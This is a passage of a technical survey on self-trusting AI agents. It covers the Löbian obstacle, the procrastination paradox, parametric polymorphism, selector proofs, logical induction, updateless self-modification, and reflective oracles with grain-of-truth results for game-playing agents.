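This reply has some force, but it overstates the advantage of proof. A proof about a machine protects people only if its assumptions about the machine's hardware and surroundings are correct. Statistical evidence can also do better than the reply suggests, since the gate of Wu and colleagues limits the total risk over any number of changes. But the gate works only for a score that someone can measure now. Nobody can run test cases on a machine that a distant descendant will design, so the reply is still right that there is a gap for long chains of successors.

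Trusting a successor's reasoning is also only part of keeping an AI aligned. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls a property of an AI *reflectively stable* if the AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. It reports that early research failed to find a utility function that makes an agent pursue some outside goal, leaves it indifferent to being shut down, and is reflectively stable. This problem concerns what the agent wants, so it would remain even if the agent could prove that all its successor's proofs were correct.

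*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Löb's theorem to AI much more broadly. It models the reasoning part of a generative AI system as a formal theory and concludes from Löb's theorem and related results that such systems have permanent logical limits, however much they grow. Every theory of this kind leaves some statements unproved, but a larger theory may prove them, as PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. So it doesn't follow that any particular task stays out of reach. A formal theory also describes language models poorly, because their outputs aren't restricted to the theorems of a fixed theory.

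Majumdar's other main result, that the gains from expanding a system must shrink towards zero, doesn't use logic. It assumes that the share of tasks a system can solve never falls. Since this share can't exceed 100%, the gains have to shrink whether the system ends up solving 60% of the tasks or all of them.

### What counts as trust

Other critics accept the theorem but dispute the definition of trust behind the obstacle. An agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on them, whether or not it can prove that they are sound. Yet the agent doesn't trust itself by that definition, which these critics take as evidence that the definition is wrong. They suggest that one agent trusts another if it treats the other's proofs as it treats its own.

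This works well if the parent stays in charge. The child can look for a proof of S(b) and send it to the parent, which checks it and then has its own proof of S(b). Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, so the child can still be very useful. But an agent that replaces itself won't be there to check the proofs, so it has to decide now whether to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet.

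Defenders of the original definition reply that trust has to mean being willing to hand over an important task. Redefining trust doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because the agent in the model still won't hand one over. They are right about that agent, but it refuses because its designers chose a rule that it may act only on a proof in T.

By Löb's theorem, an agent with a consistent theory T cannot prove in T that everything its successor proves in T is true. This rules out trusting the successor only if trust requires such a proof. The first agent's designers had no such proof either. They let it run because they believed T was sound, and they could rely on the same belief to let it hand over to an exact copy of its own code, since the copy's proofs are as reliable as the original's if T is sound. A rule that also permits improved successors is harder to write. For example, a rule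 that accepts any action that is either safe or provably acceptable under the same rule would accept every action, including dangerous ones. Under that rule, "this action is acceptable" follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable for every action.

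## Which ways around the Löbian obstacle work, and what do they cost?

An agent that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor that uses the same theory, because it would first have to prove that the theory's proofs are reliable. Since 2013 researchers have proposed several ways around this. Some let an agent approve its equals, which partly dissolves the obstacle, but they all have drawbacks. The agents lose mathematical strength, settle for less than certainty, or rely on quantities that no computer can calculate. A workaround can also make agents trust successors that will fail.

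### The procrastination paradox

Suppose there is one button, and a different agent is on duty each day, forever. The agent on day n has the goal G(n), that someone presses the button on day n or later. The agent presses it unless the theory T proves G(n+1), that someone will press it on a later day.

If T could prove its own reflection principle, the agents would fully trust one another's proofs, and the agent on day 1 could reason as follows.

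1. The agent on day 2 either presses the button or leaves it alone because T proves G(3).
2. If T proves G(3), then G(3) is true, by the reflection principle.
3. Either way, someone presses the button on day 2 or later, so G(2) is true.

This proves G(2) in T, so the agent on day 1 does not press the button. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own reflection principle is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox is still a useful test, because some repairs avoid the inconsistency but let an agent put off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that naive approaches either fail this way or run into the Löbian obstacle.

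Agents that use plain PA have the second problem. A PA proof of G(n+1) would show that some later agent presses the button, and therefore that PA doesn't prove some sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So no agent finds the proof, and every agent presses the button. That is harmless here, but these agents could never leave a job to a successor who would do it better.

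Agents that act only on proofs in sound theories can't procrastinate forever. The first agent to leave the button alone has a proof that someone will press it later, and a sound theory proves only truths. So the procrastination paradox mainly threatens workarounds that give up soundness or don't require proof.

### Theories that count down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who first described the obstacle, also proposed a repair called *parametric polymorphism*. It adds to PA a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. The resulting theory, T_κ, has an extra axiom for each formula φ: if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1) is true. An agent that learns of a proof may therefore believe a slightly weaker version of the statement proved.

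T_κ is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n+1, and so are all the theorems.

In the dam example, the goal is for the town to stay dry for κ days, counting from the day an agent acts. The parent wants to build a child that takes over tomorrow and also acts only on proofs in T_κ. Before the child takes any action, it will have proved in T_κ that the town stays dry for κ days from tomorrow. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude that the town stays dry for κ−1 days from tomorrow. Together with today, that makes κ days. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. So the parent can approve a child with the same theory, and the child can do the same for its successor. Since κ could be any number, the town in fact stays dry forever.

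According to a reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents can always approve the next one. They never discover anything about κ, so no agent stops the chain by finding that κ is smaller than the number of generations so far.

With this repair, the parent can't fully adopt the child's conclusions. If the child proves a statement that doesn't mention κ, the parent can conclude only that it is true if κ > 0. T_κ can't prove that κ > 0, because its theorems also have to hold when κ is 0. The repair therefore suits goals about keeping something safe for κ more steps. When the goal is to have the button pressed within κ days, the agents pass the test but can't delegate the task. Each agent has to press the button immediately, because κ might be 0.

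Another repair keeps ordinary theories but avoids the limit on descending chains of trust. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein published an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein later worked on such "waterfalls" with Nate Soares.

One version uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let k be the code number of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, if there is one. Almost all mathematicians believe there isn't. The theory T_n is PA plus the axiom "if k exists and is greater than n, then PA+(k−n) is consistent". As before, PA+j is PA strengthened j times with a statement of consistency. T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent by considering two cases.

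- If k doesn't exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of T_{n+1}, so T_{n+1} is consistent too.
- If k exists, T_n can check by calculation that it is greater than n+1. The extra axiom then implies that PA+(k−n) is consistent. That theory can identify k by calculation, and it has the consistency of PA+(k−n−1) as an axiom, so it proves all the axioms of T_{n+1}. Again T_{n+1} is consistent.

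The countdown starts from a number that almost certainly doesn't exist, so it never reaches the bottom. If ZFC is consistent, the extra axioms are all true, and agents using these theories can't procrastinate forever. But each generation still loses strength, because T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, while T_{n+1} can't prove its own consistency. Consistency also supports only goals of the form "this never happens", such as keeping the water below a mark.

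### Comparing a successor with its parent

The agents described so far require a proof that the successor is safe. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes an agent X that instead requires a proof comparing the successor with X. X's goal is never to lose a game, and it hands over to a program Y only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

PA trivially proves that X can't lose in fewer steps than X, so X accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts any program that PA proves will never lose. If PA is sound and X's first move is safe, then X is safe. X can't lose in one step, so Y, the program it accepts, can't either. X's game consists of its own move followed by Y's game, so X can't lose in two steps. Then Y can't lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps.

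This rule has few drawbacks. It needs no stronger theory, and the agents don't get weaker. X doesn't prove in PA that it is safe, but its designers can prove it if they assume that PA is sound, which they already had to assume when they let X act on PA's proofs. However, the rule needs a proof that compares Y with X, which may be hard to find if Y works very differently. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a post on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, links to this construction.

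The rule works only if failure happens at some definite step. An agent that never presses the button hasn't lost on any particular day, so an endless series of copies could satisfy the rule without ever pressing the button. Adding a deadline removes the problem, because missing it counts as a loss.

### Artemov's selector proofs

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov disputes the starting point of all these repairs. He argues that PA can prove its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

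Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem that PA can't prove the single sentence Con(PA), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", but argues that this sentence is too strong a statement of consistency. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. One of these extra numbers may seem to code a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real proof. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite list of sentences, "0 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

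A *selector proof* of such a list has two parts. The selector is a program that takes a number n and returns a proof in PA of the nth sentence. The verifier is one finite proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Artemov's selector, which first appeared in an earlier version of *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), finds a limit on the complexity of the formulas in the sequence coded by n. It then uses PA's definition of truth for formulas below that limit, as in the short proofs of Con(n), to prove that no formula in the sequence is 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and many other theories.

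The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't give the parent the theorem it needs. For each proof d and action b, PA proves "if d is a proof of S(b), then S(b)", where S(b) means that the goal holds if the child takes action b. But the parent has to decide before the child has found any proofs, so it needs a single theorem that covers every d. That theorem is the reflection principle for S(b), and by Löb's theorem, PA proves this principle only if it already proves S(b). Grobner says explicitly that selector proofs provide no general step from provability to truth.

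Artemov's point about infinitely large numbers doesn't help either. Artemov notes that PA can't define which numbers are the ordinary ones. A parent that reasons in PA therefore can't limit its theorem to real proofs.

Artemov is right that no theorem prevents a machine from verifying its actual derivations one by one. But a parent that stays in charge can already check each of the child's proofs without selectors.

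We could instead change the parent's rule so that it may act on selector proofs. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows exactly what this would add. Let F be a property of numbers that a program can check. PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on if and only if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then F(n) is true for every n". The "if" direction has a short proof. If F(n) is true, PA can prove it by calculation. If F(n) is false, the assumed implication means that PA is inconsistent, so it proves F(n) along with everything else.

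For goals such as keeping the water below a mark, acting on selector proofs therefore amounts to using PA+1. This parent can approve a child that uses ordinary proofs in PA, but it meets the same obstacle one level up with a child that uses its own, more permissive rule. To approve that child, it would need a selector proof that PA+1 is consistent, and Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no such proof. Gadsby also shows that selector proofs about selector proofs add no further power.

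The second half of Gadsby's argument also yields a very simple selector for consistency. Given a number n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that shows this. If so, it uses the contradiction to prove that n doesn't code one. Grobner notes that this works whether or not the theory is consistent. Artemov calls such selectors "gerrymandered" and excludes them by requiring that a selector come from a genuine mathematical argument. Artemov adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement about which formula really expresses consistency.

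That is a fair reply in a debate about what consistency means, but it makes little difference for a parent program, because both selectors establish the same theorem, that PA proves each sentence on the list. Logicians have so far been cautious about Artemov's larger claim to have proved consistency. Gadsby declines to judge it, but calls the limit on selector proofs firm. Grobner sees selector proofs as a real level of assurance between checking single cases and proving Con(PA), and says they don't challenge Gödel's theorem.

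More usefully for a designer, PA proves the consistency of each finite subset of its axioms. A parent that uses all of PA can therefore approve a child restricted to such a subset, for goals of the "never" kind. The child is weaker than the parent, but a large subset may be enough for any mathematics its work requires.

### Changing what the box means

Another way to escape Löb's theorem is to use a notion of provability that fails at least one of the derivability conditions, but it is easy to choose an uninformative one. Grobner gives the example of calling a sentence "provable" if PA proves it and it isn't 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense, because the definition excludes it.

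*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the problem also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, several of which become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem and are meant to remain reasonable models of human knowledge and belief.

Replacing proof with probability is a more natural way to weaken the derivability conditions, but exact self-knowledge can still lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers an agent that is always certain of its own certainties. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent is not certain of λ". If the agent were certain of λ, it would be certain that it is certain of λ, and therefore also certain that λ is false. So it isn't certain of λ. But this is equivalent to λ, so the agent has a proof of λ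 and becomes certain of it, a contradiction.

### Probabilities that are almost sure of themselves

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoid this contradiction by allowing a tiny amount of uncertainty. Let P assign a probability to every sentence in a language that extends arithmetic with a symbol Pr, which stands for P itself. P is *coherent* if it obeys the usual laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. The reflection scheme requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

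if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own values to any finite precision, but not necessarily to statements of their exact values. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(L) < 1/2". If P(L) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(L) < 1/2", and so to L. If P(L) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(L) > 1/2", so P(L) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be 1/2. Because the inequalities are strict, P can then assign probability 1/2 to "Pr(L) < 1/2" and 1/2 to its negation.

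The existence proof uses a fixed point. For each coherent P, let f(P) be the set of all coherent P′ that assign probability 1 to every true statement about P of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b". The fixed point we need is a P that belongs to f(P). Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps, guarantees one if three conditions hold.

1. f(P) is never empty, because we can interpret Pr as P and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true.
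2. Any mixture of two members of f(P) is also in f(P), because if both are certain of a statement, so is the mixture.
3. If a sequence of P's approaches a limit and members of their f-sets approach one too, the second limit belongs to the f-set of the first. This uses the strict inequalities. If a < P(φ) < b in the limit, the same is true from some point in the sequence on.

The theorem applies here because the set of coherent P's is convex and compact. Reflective oracles rest on a similar proof.

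No program can compute P. If one could, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic and keep each sentence or its negation, always choosing one that gave the sentences kept so far a positive joint probability. This would produce a computable, consistent theory that includes PA and decides every sentence of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem and its later refinements rule out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that if P must also be fully tied to the truth about the natural numbers, no formula of arithmetic can even define it.

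P also fails the procrastination test. Suppose each agent can look up P and presses the button only if P(G(n+1)) is below 0.9. If this value were below 0.9 for some n, P(G(n+2)) would be too, because G(n+2) implies G(n+1). By the reflection scheme, P would assign probability 1 to this, and therefore to the agent on day n+1 pressing the button. P(G(n+1)) would then be 1, which is a contradiction. So P(G(n+1)) is at least 0.9 for every n, no agent presses the button, and P assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to something that never happens.

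### A market in mathematical beliefs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a market that sets a price for each sentence every day while a slow deductive process reveals more theorems. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the price works like a probability. *Logical induction incomplete* stresses that the system takes the output of an ordinary theorem prover and assigns probabilities to what is still unproved, rather than being a new kind of prover.

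A trader is any strategy that a program can carry out in polynomial time and whose orders change continuously with the prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount, where an outcome is possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by giving the traders limited budgets and combining them into a single trader. The algorithm then computes daily prices at which this trader can't gain. To show that such prices exist, they use a rule that raises a sentence's price if the trader would buy and lowers it if the trader would sell. Brouwer's theorem guarantees prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade, buys shares for $1 that pay at most $1, or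 sells shares for nothing that may have to pay out. A search through fractions finds prices that are close enough.

The market also prices sentences about itself. Let L_n be the sentence "the price of L_n on day n is below 50 cents". If the price were 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares sure to pay $1. If it were 51 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. So the price approaches 50 cents. A trader can't exploit whether the price is just above or just below 50 cents, because its orders must change continuously with the price.

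Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs. Roughly, if we ask an inductor on day n for the probability of φ, given that it will assign φ a probability above 80% on day 2^n, it answers at least 80%, with an error that vanishes as n grows. It doesn't need to know what its later probability will be or how it will compute it. The proof-based agent lacked this kind of trust in unknown reasoning.

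The guarantee applies only in the long run, and nobody knows in general how long that takes. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The guarantee covers trust in the same market's later prices, which is weaker than trust in a successor with a new design.

Its agents can procrastinate too. Suppose the agent on day n presses the button only if that day's price of G(n+1) is below 90 cents. If agents pressed it on infinitely many days, every G(n+1) would be true, and PA could prove each one by calculating the market's prices up to the next press. Traders could then profit by buying these shares whenever they were cheap, so the price would approach $1. But the price would eventually stay above 90 cents, and nobody would press after that. So the agents press the button only finitely many times. After the last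 press, the market still assigns a probability of at least 90% every day to another press, which never comes. Traders who bet against it aren't guaranteed a profit, because no number of days without a press rules out a later one.

### Giving agents a reason not to wait

Agents that maximise expected value can have the same problem. Suppose an agent values pressing the button at 1, no matter when it happens, and let V be the value it expects if it acts as well as it can. It can press and get 1, or pass the job to an identical agent and expect V, so V = max(1, V). V = 1 is a fixed point of this equation even if every agent passes the job on and the true value is 0.

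*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* calls this "infinite buck-passing" and notes that both reflective oracles and Christiano's logic are subject to it. It suggests that discounting would probably avoid the problem. If each day's delay reduces the value by 10%, the equation becomes V = max(1, 0.9V). The only solution is V = 1, and passing is worth only 0.9, so the agent presses. A 10% chance that each successor fails has the same effect.

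Discounting works by changing what the agent wants. To use an example from the same discussion, a discounting agent has to accept that there is some length of time for which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to exist and then die as to exist indefinitely. A deadline also solves the problem, but only for tasks that have one.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

Recent work defines trust in terms of preference instead of proof. For Demski and colleagues, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Their theorems concern *updateless* agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Before these theorems, the claim that such agents tile was only a conjecture, according to the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, where one participant argued that it was probably false.

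The first theorem is easy to prove. If an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and the world rewards only what it does and not how it decides, then it can gain nothing by modifying itself that it couldn't gain by choosing a different policy. But this agent makes only one choice, so no earlier decision has to trust a later one. A more realistic agent chooses its response to each situation separately, and it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, and it would then have a reason to modify itself into an agent that chooses green both times.

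The main theorem assumes that traps like this don't occur and that a modification changes only one response. The agent has to know that it will follow its decision rule later, but not what it will choose. Under these and a few other assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The strongest assumption is that the agent values its later choice correctly before knowing what it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The assumption also holds if the agent overestimates its later choice, which is the mistake the procrastinating agents make. So the theorem doesn't show that the agent is right to be content with its future self.

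*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with a learning process. It shows that if the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. It also gives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. One condition is that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The paper also considers replacing this condition with a requirement that the agent explore.

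Even if the average error approaches zero, occasional errors can be large, and a self-modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good permanent modifications are, because it never gets to observe all their consequences.

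## Can agents predict others that are predicting them?

An agent that relies on its successors has to predict agents at least as capable as itself. So does an AI that negotiates with other AIs, but those AIs are also predicting it. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player's best move depends on the other's move, which depends on what the other expects.

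One objection is that such players can never finish predicting each other. If each predicts the other by running its code, the matcher simulates the mismatcher, which simulates the matcher, and so on, and neither ever moves. This regress shows that this method of prediction fails when both players use it, but it doesn't prove that every method does.

A stronger objection is a diagonal argument. Suppose a program P reads the moves so far, always halts, and outputs its estimate of the probability that the mismatcher shows heads next. The mismatcher can run P on the same moves, then show tails if the estimate is at least 1/2 and heads otherwise. P then never gives the actual move a probability above 1/2, however long the game lasts. The mismatcher is itself an ordinary program and needs only slightly more time than P. So no program can learn to predict every program that might play against it.

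### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who learn about each other in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. The player updates this prior after every round and chooses whatever maximises its expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior gives the opponent's real strategy some positive probability, however small, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The positive probability is called the *grain of truth*.

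The condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also a Bayesian whose strategy is a best response to its own prior. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to an unknown member of the class. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Strategy number t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who expects an opponent of this kind does best to cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect for good, which is also a strategy in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's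 last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't repair this by adding the missing strategy. If we add one player's best response to the strategies the other player considers, the other player's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. That new response may then be missing from the strategies the first player considers. A solution has to be a fixed point, which is a class of strategies that contains the best responses it gives rise to. The class of all possible strategies doesn't work either, because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability.

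### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only computable environments. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, an environment containing another AIXI is not among them. Its prior therefore lacks a "grain of truth" in that case, meaning that it gives the true environment zero probability.

Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that more computing power doesn't close this gap. A predictor is *optimal* for a class of hypotheses if, for each hypothesis, there is a fixed positive fraction such that the predictor gives every sequence of observations at least that fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. If all programs can consult an oracle that always gives definite answers, such as a halting oracle, then calculating the optimal predictor's forecasts for the resulting class requires a stronger oracle. But letting programs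 consult the stronger oracle adds new hypotheses, and the optimal predictor for the larger class is again out of reach.

The mismatcher's trick explains why. If programs with the oracle could calculate the forecasts, one of them could always output the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor would give each new bit a probability of about 1/2 or less, so its probability for the whole sequence would shrink towards zero. But the program is itself a hypothesis in the class and gives that sequence probability 1, so the predictor's probability would eventually fall below any fixed positive fraction of the program's.

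### An oracle that may answer at random

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an oracle that doesn't always give definite answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines it for machines that output 0 or 1. These machines can flip coins and query the oracle, even about machines that use the same oracle.

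A query names a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The oracle is *reflective* if for every T and x there is a number q that governs its answers:

- if p < q, the oracle answers "yes";
- if p > q, it answers "no";
- if p = q, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of "yes".

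If T always halts with an output, q must be the exact probability that T outputs 1. If T sometimes runs forever, q must be at least the probability of output 1 and at most one minus the probability of output 0. For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise never halts. Then q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, because the oracle can assign any part of the missing 20% to output 1 and the rest to output 0.

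A machine can find q to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries narrow the interval to a width of 1/1024. The search never runs T, so two players can ask about each other without starting the endless simulation.

The contrary machine is no longer a problem. Suppose T queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". T always halts, so q is the probability that T outputs 1.

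- If q were above 1/2, the oracle would answer "yes" and T would output 0 for certain, so q would be 0.
- If q were below 1/2, the oracle would answer "no" and T would output 1 for certain, so q would be 1.
- If q is 1/2, the threshold equals q and the oracle may answer at random. T outputs 1 exactly when the answer is "no", so "yes" and "no" must each have probability 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip.

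A more elaborate machine might avoid the threshold 1/2, where the oracle's answer can be random, by querying thresholds closer and closer to 1/2 from both sides until it determines whether its own q is above or below 1/2. It then does the opposite. If q were above 1/2, the machine would eventually detect this and output 0 for certain, which is a contradiction, and the same happens if q is below 1/2. If q is exactly 1/2, the machine runs forever, so the oracle may assign it any q, including 1/2, and there is no contradiction. A box whose response jumps at 1/2 can defeat every announced probability because it can read the number exactly, which machines that use a reflective oracle can't do.

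### Why reflective oracles exist

The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on what the machines do, which in turn depends on the oracle's answers. The existence proof therefore uses a fixed point, much like Christiano and colleagues' proof that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly.

One infinite table lists the probability of "yes" for every query, and a second lists a value of q for every machine at every stage of its calculation. Given any such pair of tables, the following rule determines which pairs count as corrections of it.

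1. The corrected probability of "yes" is 1 if p is below the listed q and 0 if p is above it. If p equals the listed q, any probability is allowed.
2. The corrected q looks one step ahead. It is 1 if the machine is about to output 1, and 0 if it is about to output 0. If the machine is about to flip a coin, the corrected q is the average of the values listed for the two possible next stages. If it is about to query the oracle, the average is weighted by the listed probability of "yes".

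A pair that counts as a correction of itself gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The set of pairs is convex and compact because all entries lie between 0 and 1. The theorem's other conditions also hold, much as in Christiano and colleagues' proof.

The proof also shows why the oracle needs random answers. As q rises past p, the required answer jumps from "no" to "yes". If the oracle couldn't randomize between the two, a fixed point at the jump might not exist, and for the contrary machine it doesn't.

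Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a search that converges to one. At stage k, the search considers tables of probabilities for the first k queries, in steps of 1/2^k. It runs the machines in those queries for k steps and discards any table that conflicts with their behaviour. It then extends a surviving table to stage k+1, and backtracks if no extension survives. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often, and its tables converge to a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore limit-computable, though nobody can tell in general when the search has come close.

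### Why ordinary coin flips are not enough

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to any query to within 1/3. Then a machine could use that program to estimate how the oracle would answer the question "Does this machine output 1 with probability above 1/2?", and output 0 if "yes" is likelier and 1 if "no" is likelier. This machine always halts and flips no coins, so its output is certain, and the oracle's probability of "yes" must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. An estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell these apart, so the machine does the opposite of what the oracle says, which is impossible.

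The same reasoning explains why randomness protects the reflective oracle from self-reference arguments but does not protect a self-modification gate with bounded error. The gate is a program, so its opponent can calculate its probabilities and react to them. But a machine that queries the oracle can only sample its answers, so when those answers are random, the machine's behaviour is random too.

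### Players inside their own class

With a reflective oracle, the players' best responses belong to the class of strategies that the players reason about. Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a machine with the oracle can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. If a machine sometimes fails to halt, the oracle's values of q fill in the missing probabilities, so every machine yields a proper strategy. A machine with the oracle can also carry out a mixture that gives every strategy in the class a positive weight, and each player uses this mixture as its prior.

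A player then has to choose the better action. It can calculate the expected value of each action to any precision, but if the two values are equal, no finite calculation will confirm it. So the player describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the expected values of heads and tails on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, but both actions are equally good.

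The only equilibrium in a single round of matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. If either player favoured one side, the other would have a definite best reply, and the favoured side would stop being a good choice. The oracle's random answers to tied comparisons can supply the equilibrium probabilities.

Wyeth and colleagues first prove the result for players who know one another's code. The recursion theorem lets each player's machine obtain every player's code, including its own, and the machine can then use the oracle to find a best response. Every computable game therefore has a Nash equilibrium that machines with the oracle can play.

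They then consider players who know the game but not one another's strategies. Because the class contains the players' best responses, each prior has a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any computable repeated game, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, each ends up choosing heads about half the time.

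If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads. The mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. But each player is almost certain, from its prior, that any departure from its routine will lead to zero reward forever. Neither ever tries anything else, so neither finds out that this is false.

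*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap by making players explore. Each player picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. They may still respond badly in situations that never come up, because they have no experience that would correct their beliefs about those situations.

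### Two theorems that seemed to rule this out

Two results that predate reflective oracles suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither applies to their class.

The economist John Nachbar studied repeated games in which being predictable lowers a player's payoff, as in matching pennies. He proved that no class of strategies can have all of the following properties.

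- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other.
- *Caution and symmetry*: making a simple change to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the class.
- *Purity*: for every strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- *Consistency*: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

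The reflective class lacks purity, which requires every strategy in the class to have a deterministic partner, also in the class, that only makes moves the strategy might make. For a strategy that flips a fair coin every round, "always heads" is such a partner. But consider a strategy that in round t asks the oracle whether machine number t would output 1 with a probability above 1/2, given the moves so far, and then makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some machine on the list, say number 50. In round 50, the contrary strategy is certain to make a different move from that machine, so no deterministic strategy in the class can be its partner. The diagonal argument helps the construction here, because Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply without purity.

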